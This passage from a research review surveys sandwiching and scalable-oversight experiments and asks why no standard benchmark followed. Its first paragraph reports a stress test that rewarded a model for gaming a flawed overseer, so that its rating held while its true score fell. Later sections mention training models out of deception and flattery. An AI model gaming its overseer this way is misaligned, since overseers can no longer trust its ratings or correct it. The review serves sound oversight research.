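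The researchers also stress-tested the result, since one successful sandwiching run usually shows only that a technique worked once, and that could depend on the settings. They put pressure on the model to cheat by giving it an extra reward for the difference between a flawed overseer's rating and a flawless overseer's rating. In direct training, with an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, the model's true score fell by about 0.65 but its rating fell by only 0.05. Under consultancy, it took a worse overseer and twice as much pressure to produce a loss of about 0.3. Alongside the score, a benchmark could report how much pressure a protocol withstands before the overseer's rating diverges from the truth.

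### Five points

The table scores these experiments, except for the hackathon project, on five features of the original design. It also includes three related studies, by Burns et al., Kenton et al. and Recchia et al., in which a weaker party oversees or evaluates a stronger model. "No expert data" means that the overseers got no answers, labels or written material from experts.

| Study | Human non-experts | Experts judge at the end | No expert data | Protocol trains the model | Floor and ceiling |
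|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No, answer keys | No, participants saw the answers afterwards | No | Floor measured, ceiling partly estimated |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No, answer key | No, judges saw the answers afterwards | No | Yes |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | No, a smaller model | No, correct labels | No, the teacher learned from correct labels | Yes | Yes |
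| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | No, weaker models | No, answer keys | Yes, in the main runs | No | Floor measured, ceiling on some tasks |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No, answer key | In one of two experiments | No | Floor measured, no ceiling |
| *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* | No, programs | No, a flawless program | Yes, except in the runs that rewarded cheating | Yes | Yes |
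| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | One person, on ten cases | No, a model | In one of two training runs | Only the model that asks the questions | Floor measured, no ceiling |

None of the studies found meets all five points. The word game study comes closest, meeting three. None had experts judge the result at the end. Experts instead wrote questions or answer keys earlier, which works only for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

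The search also found no experiment in which human non-experts trained a model on a task they couldn't check, which is the situation in Cotra's health example. The studies with human overseers kept the model fixed, and those that trained a model used a program or another model as the overseer. Bowman and colleagues had expected researchers to drop their two simplifications, the fixed model and the answer key, once it became clearer which techniques were promising. Four years later, the search found no study with human participants that had dropped either one.

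A progress metric also needs the same score on the same task at two dates. None found. Three results come near it:

- Bowman's team repeated its MMLU experiment with a stronger model, and Recchia and colleagues analysed the transcripts. The search found no publication that sets the two accuracies side by side as a measure of progress.
- Researchers have used QuALITY for sandwiching-style experiments since 2022. Participants averaged 77% in the Anthropic experiment and judges got 84% in the human debates a year later. But the two groups had different access to the story, and guessing would have scored 25% in one experiment and 50% in the other.
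- Burns and colleagues reported a performance gap recovered of about 0.1 for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Anthropic's agents reached 0.97 on a similar task in 2026. The formula is the same, but the models and data are different, and neither experiment includes a protocol for questioning the stronger model.

### What people said about it at the time

About 20 months after Cotra's post, a reviewer called it important and worthy but wrote that there hadn't been much sandwiching work to judge it by. The one big follow-up the reviewer knew of was the artificial sandwiching work in Bowman's group. The shortage wasn't due to a lack of interest in steering models, since a small industry had grown up around training language models on human feedback. The reviewer had suggested projects modelled on the post several times, and all of them were still under way.

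Also in 2022, *AI alignment prize suggestion* proposed that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offer prizes for a "true" sandwiching project, with the amount depending on how impressive and how general the method was. It warned of many ways of "slightly cheating" on the ban on expert information. The search found no such prize. No study in the table would have met the full standard, because the studies that kept expert information out of training didn't use groups of people as overseers.

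Others recommended sandwiching without running it. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises researchers who collect ratings of summaries to select and train their raters carefully first. They should look for sandwiching techniques only if the ratings of non-experts and experts still differ, for example on texts about computer science. The paper sketches one technique, in which two models debate a summary in front of the rater, one trained on human critiques of summaries and the other on positive comments. The search found no run of this experiment.

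Cotra was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching when a reader later asked her about it. Bowman had written in 2022 that he would prioritize experiments with real people in his own work, because most plausible ways of aligning AI involve human input at some point and researchers had little practice collecting it. These are statements of intent from people who had reason to like the idea, but they show that it faded for some reason other than its main advocates abandoning it.

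### Why no benchmark followed

These sources describe particular obstacles but don't directly address why no standard benchmark followed. The link between each obstacle and the lack of a benchmark is inferred.

The effort of working with people is the best-documented obstacle. Bowman put the set-up time for one experiment at several weeks, and Zhou and colleagues write that they tested their system with one person on ten cases because of limited resources. Money alone doesn't seem to be the problem, at least for a large company, since telling apart two protocols that differ by 5 points would cost a few thousand dollars. Several teams did recruit people, sometimes more than a hundred. Effort explains why human experiments are rare and small, but not why the teams that ran them didn't use each other's set-ups.

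Sandwiching teams had tasks in common. Any team could download MMLU, QuALITY or GPQA, and Bowman and colleagues presented as a main result that existing datasets were good enough for evaluating oversight techniques. But teams didn't share the rest of the experimental setup, such as how long people get, how many answers they choose from and which model they oversee. I found no team that ran a public leaderboard, but that is part of what needs explaining, so it can't count as a separate cause.

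Researchers in the neighbouring field of alignment auditing look for hidden problems in a model. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* defines their job as building tools that raise the performance of auditing agents on a suite of standard testbeds, but cautions that many conditions must be met before that number is a reasonable measure of progress. The search found no comparable call to build a standard suite for sandwiching with people.

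The 2022 reviewer blamed incentives, suggesting that the idea of holding back your own model to understand something better doesn't spread well. Cotra had already described the commercial disincentive. Sandwiching deliberately avoids using the best overseers for the job, which makes everything harder than it would be for someone who only wants a useful model. She also wrote that few organisations offered jobs doing such work. Open Philanthropy, where she worked, was very uncertain whether to prioritise it and wasn't seeking grant applications on it.

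This fits the small number of runs, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published at least one experiment of this general kind between 2022 and 2024, so laboratories were willing to handicap an overseer or a model for a paper. A benchmark, however, needs somebody to maintain it, recruit new participants and rerun old protocols on new models, and that work probably earns less credit than a new method. The sources found for this report don't make this last point. The best evidence for it would be a group that tried to maintain such a benchmark and gave up, but nobody seems to have done so.

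Faster substitutes for human participants explain more of why no standard human benchmark followed. Bowman proposed replacing the non-expert with a weaker model in the same year as the Anthropic experiment, and four of the six later studies in the table used models or programs for all or nearly all of the overseeing. When a substitute returns results in hours, a team has little reason to organise weeks of human work for every new idea. But a benchmark could have used the substitutes themselves, with the same weak judge, strong model and questions each time, so their availability doesn't explain why no standard benchmark of that kind followed. The package that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published in 2025 was a step in that direction but didn't catch on.

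Models overtook the reference scores too quickly for any series on exam questions to last. If a team had started an annual series on GPQA when the dataset came out in November 2023, then by the second entry o1 would already have been ahead of the experts OpenAI recruited. But this does not fully explain the lack of a standard benchmark. After the first experiment appeared, models took more than a year to reach the expert estimate on MMLU, and the search found no second team that reported a comparable score in that time. Teams could also have kept an older model in the middle, though they would have learned less about new ones.

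A final possible reason for the lack of a standard benchmark is that the experiments used different scores. These included accuracy, calibration error, a logarithmic score, the share of requirements met, the gap recovered, macro-F1, Elo ratings and the agent score difference. Most teams picked the score that suited their own set-up, with little open dispute. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues were an exception, arguing that the existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols and that the field lacked a systematic way to compare protocols. They introduced their own metric, which added to the variety of scores.

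The table and these obstacles suggest a simpler explanation. A standard benchmark had to use either tasks with an answer key, which models soon master, or tasks without one, which experts have to judge in every round. Cotra asked for the second kind, but every study in the table avoided paying experts to judge at the end. This explanation is also an inference, but it predicts that alignment problems a computer can score without experts should have benchmarks, and they do.

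### Benchmarks and production use in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner drew this contrast in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave AI agents the job of training small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). They chose these problems partly because many of them have public benchmarks. Their examples of alignment tasks that are hard to supervise are scalable oversight, for which they cite the 2022 sandwiching paper, and getting a model to reveal what it knows.

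Their score, the closed fraction, has the same form as the gap recovered. The baseline is the untrained model's measured score, and the optimum is always 1, the benchmark's maximum, so nobody has to find experts to establish it. For each kind of behaviour, the agents try to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, so a method that leaves one benchmark at its baseline scores zero. A further benchmark stays hidden from the agents. A method also fails if it makes the model worse at general tests such as MMLU.

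The best-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of behaviour. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. A sandwiching standard built on one or two datasets could likewise reward methods that work only on those datasets.

This way of doing research also makes sandwiching harder to use for scoring. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour to find the best one, and an agent costs about $4 an hour. At an earlier estimate of 100 hours of human answers per protocol, scoring 150 protocols with people would take 15,000 hours. Chen and colleagues did pay for human work on a single baseline. They gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose their own methods, at $150 an hour, for a total of at most about $34,000. Every other score came from software.

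The clearest statement on whether anyone uses these protocols outside experiments is in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026). The paper cites Kenton and colleagues for progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories don't document everything they do, so this doesn't show that nobody uses them. But it is consistent with an Anthropic researcher's comment in an online discussion that the company still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

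Bodkin and colleagues also question whether difficulty is the urgent problem. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code. In their view, the volume could overwhelm human overseers long before models write things no expert can understand. A sandwiching experiment gives a person one hard question and a fixed amount of time, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone has to approve far more work than they can read, even if they could understand every line.

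Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy that tests the overseers rather than the protocol. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody on the team understood it well enough, work on it would stop until somebody did. The auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a good explanation, so this remedy also depends on people who understand the work and would not help once nobody does. Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of it.

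### What later experiments kept

A count of complete runs understates how widely sandwiching has been used. Most later experiments on debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training use its basic arrangement, in which researchers know the correct answer, hide it from a weaker overseer and check whether the overseer finds it. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the 2022 experiment as a first proof of concept. It lists weak-to-strong training among the methods assessed by sandwiching, along with tests that models write and label in place of people.

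That count is generous because the last two leave out human non-experts. It is also unclear how much of the arrangement came from Cotra. Recchia and colleagues trace the idea back to Irving and Askell's 2019 essay, and before the Anthropic paper appeared, the group at New York University had tested human judges who had too little time to read a story. Cotra contributed the name and the explicit comparison with experts. Later teams mostly adopted the weaker overseer and left the experts out.

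Some defenders claim more for the 2022 result. One participant in the same online discussion argued that alignment can proceed by induction, with each aligned model helping people align the next, slightly stronger one. As evidence that this step works, the participant cited the sandwiching paper, saying that it showed weak humans and AIs supervising a stronger, misaligned model and that this had worked wonderfully.

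The experiment doesn't support that reading. Participants had no second AI to help them, only the model they were questioning. They didn't align that model, which stayed unchanged, and no successor followed. Bowman and colleagues judged the method too weak for high-stakes use. Better evidence for induction comes from the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, where a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, did better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. But that experiment used puzzles with known answers and models that had no incentive to mislead anyone.

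The Anthropic researcher agreed that passing alignment from model to model is the main hope and thought there was a reasonable chance it would work, but worried that if capabilities grow exponentially, the gap between one model and the next will keep widening, making each hand-over harder than the last. Another participant replied that whether the gap widens depends on how capability is measured. Ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen roughly in a straight line, which suggests a constant gap. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but that is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researcher doubted that overseeing a system smarter than oneself can be split into shorter tasks the way this argument requires.

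Neither kind of trend measures oversight. Running the same sandwiching task and protocol with each new model, and comparing the scores, would show more directly whether the hand-overs were getting harder. No such series turned up in the search.
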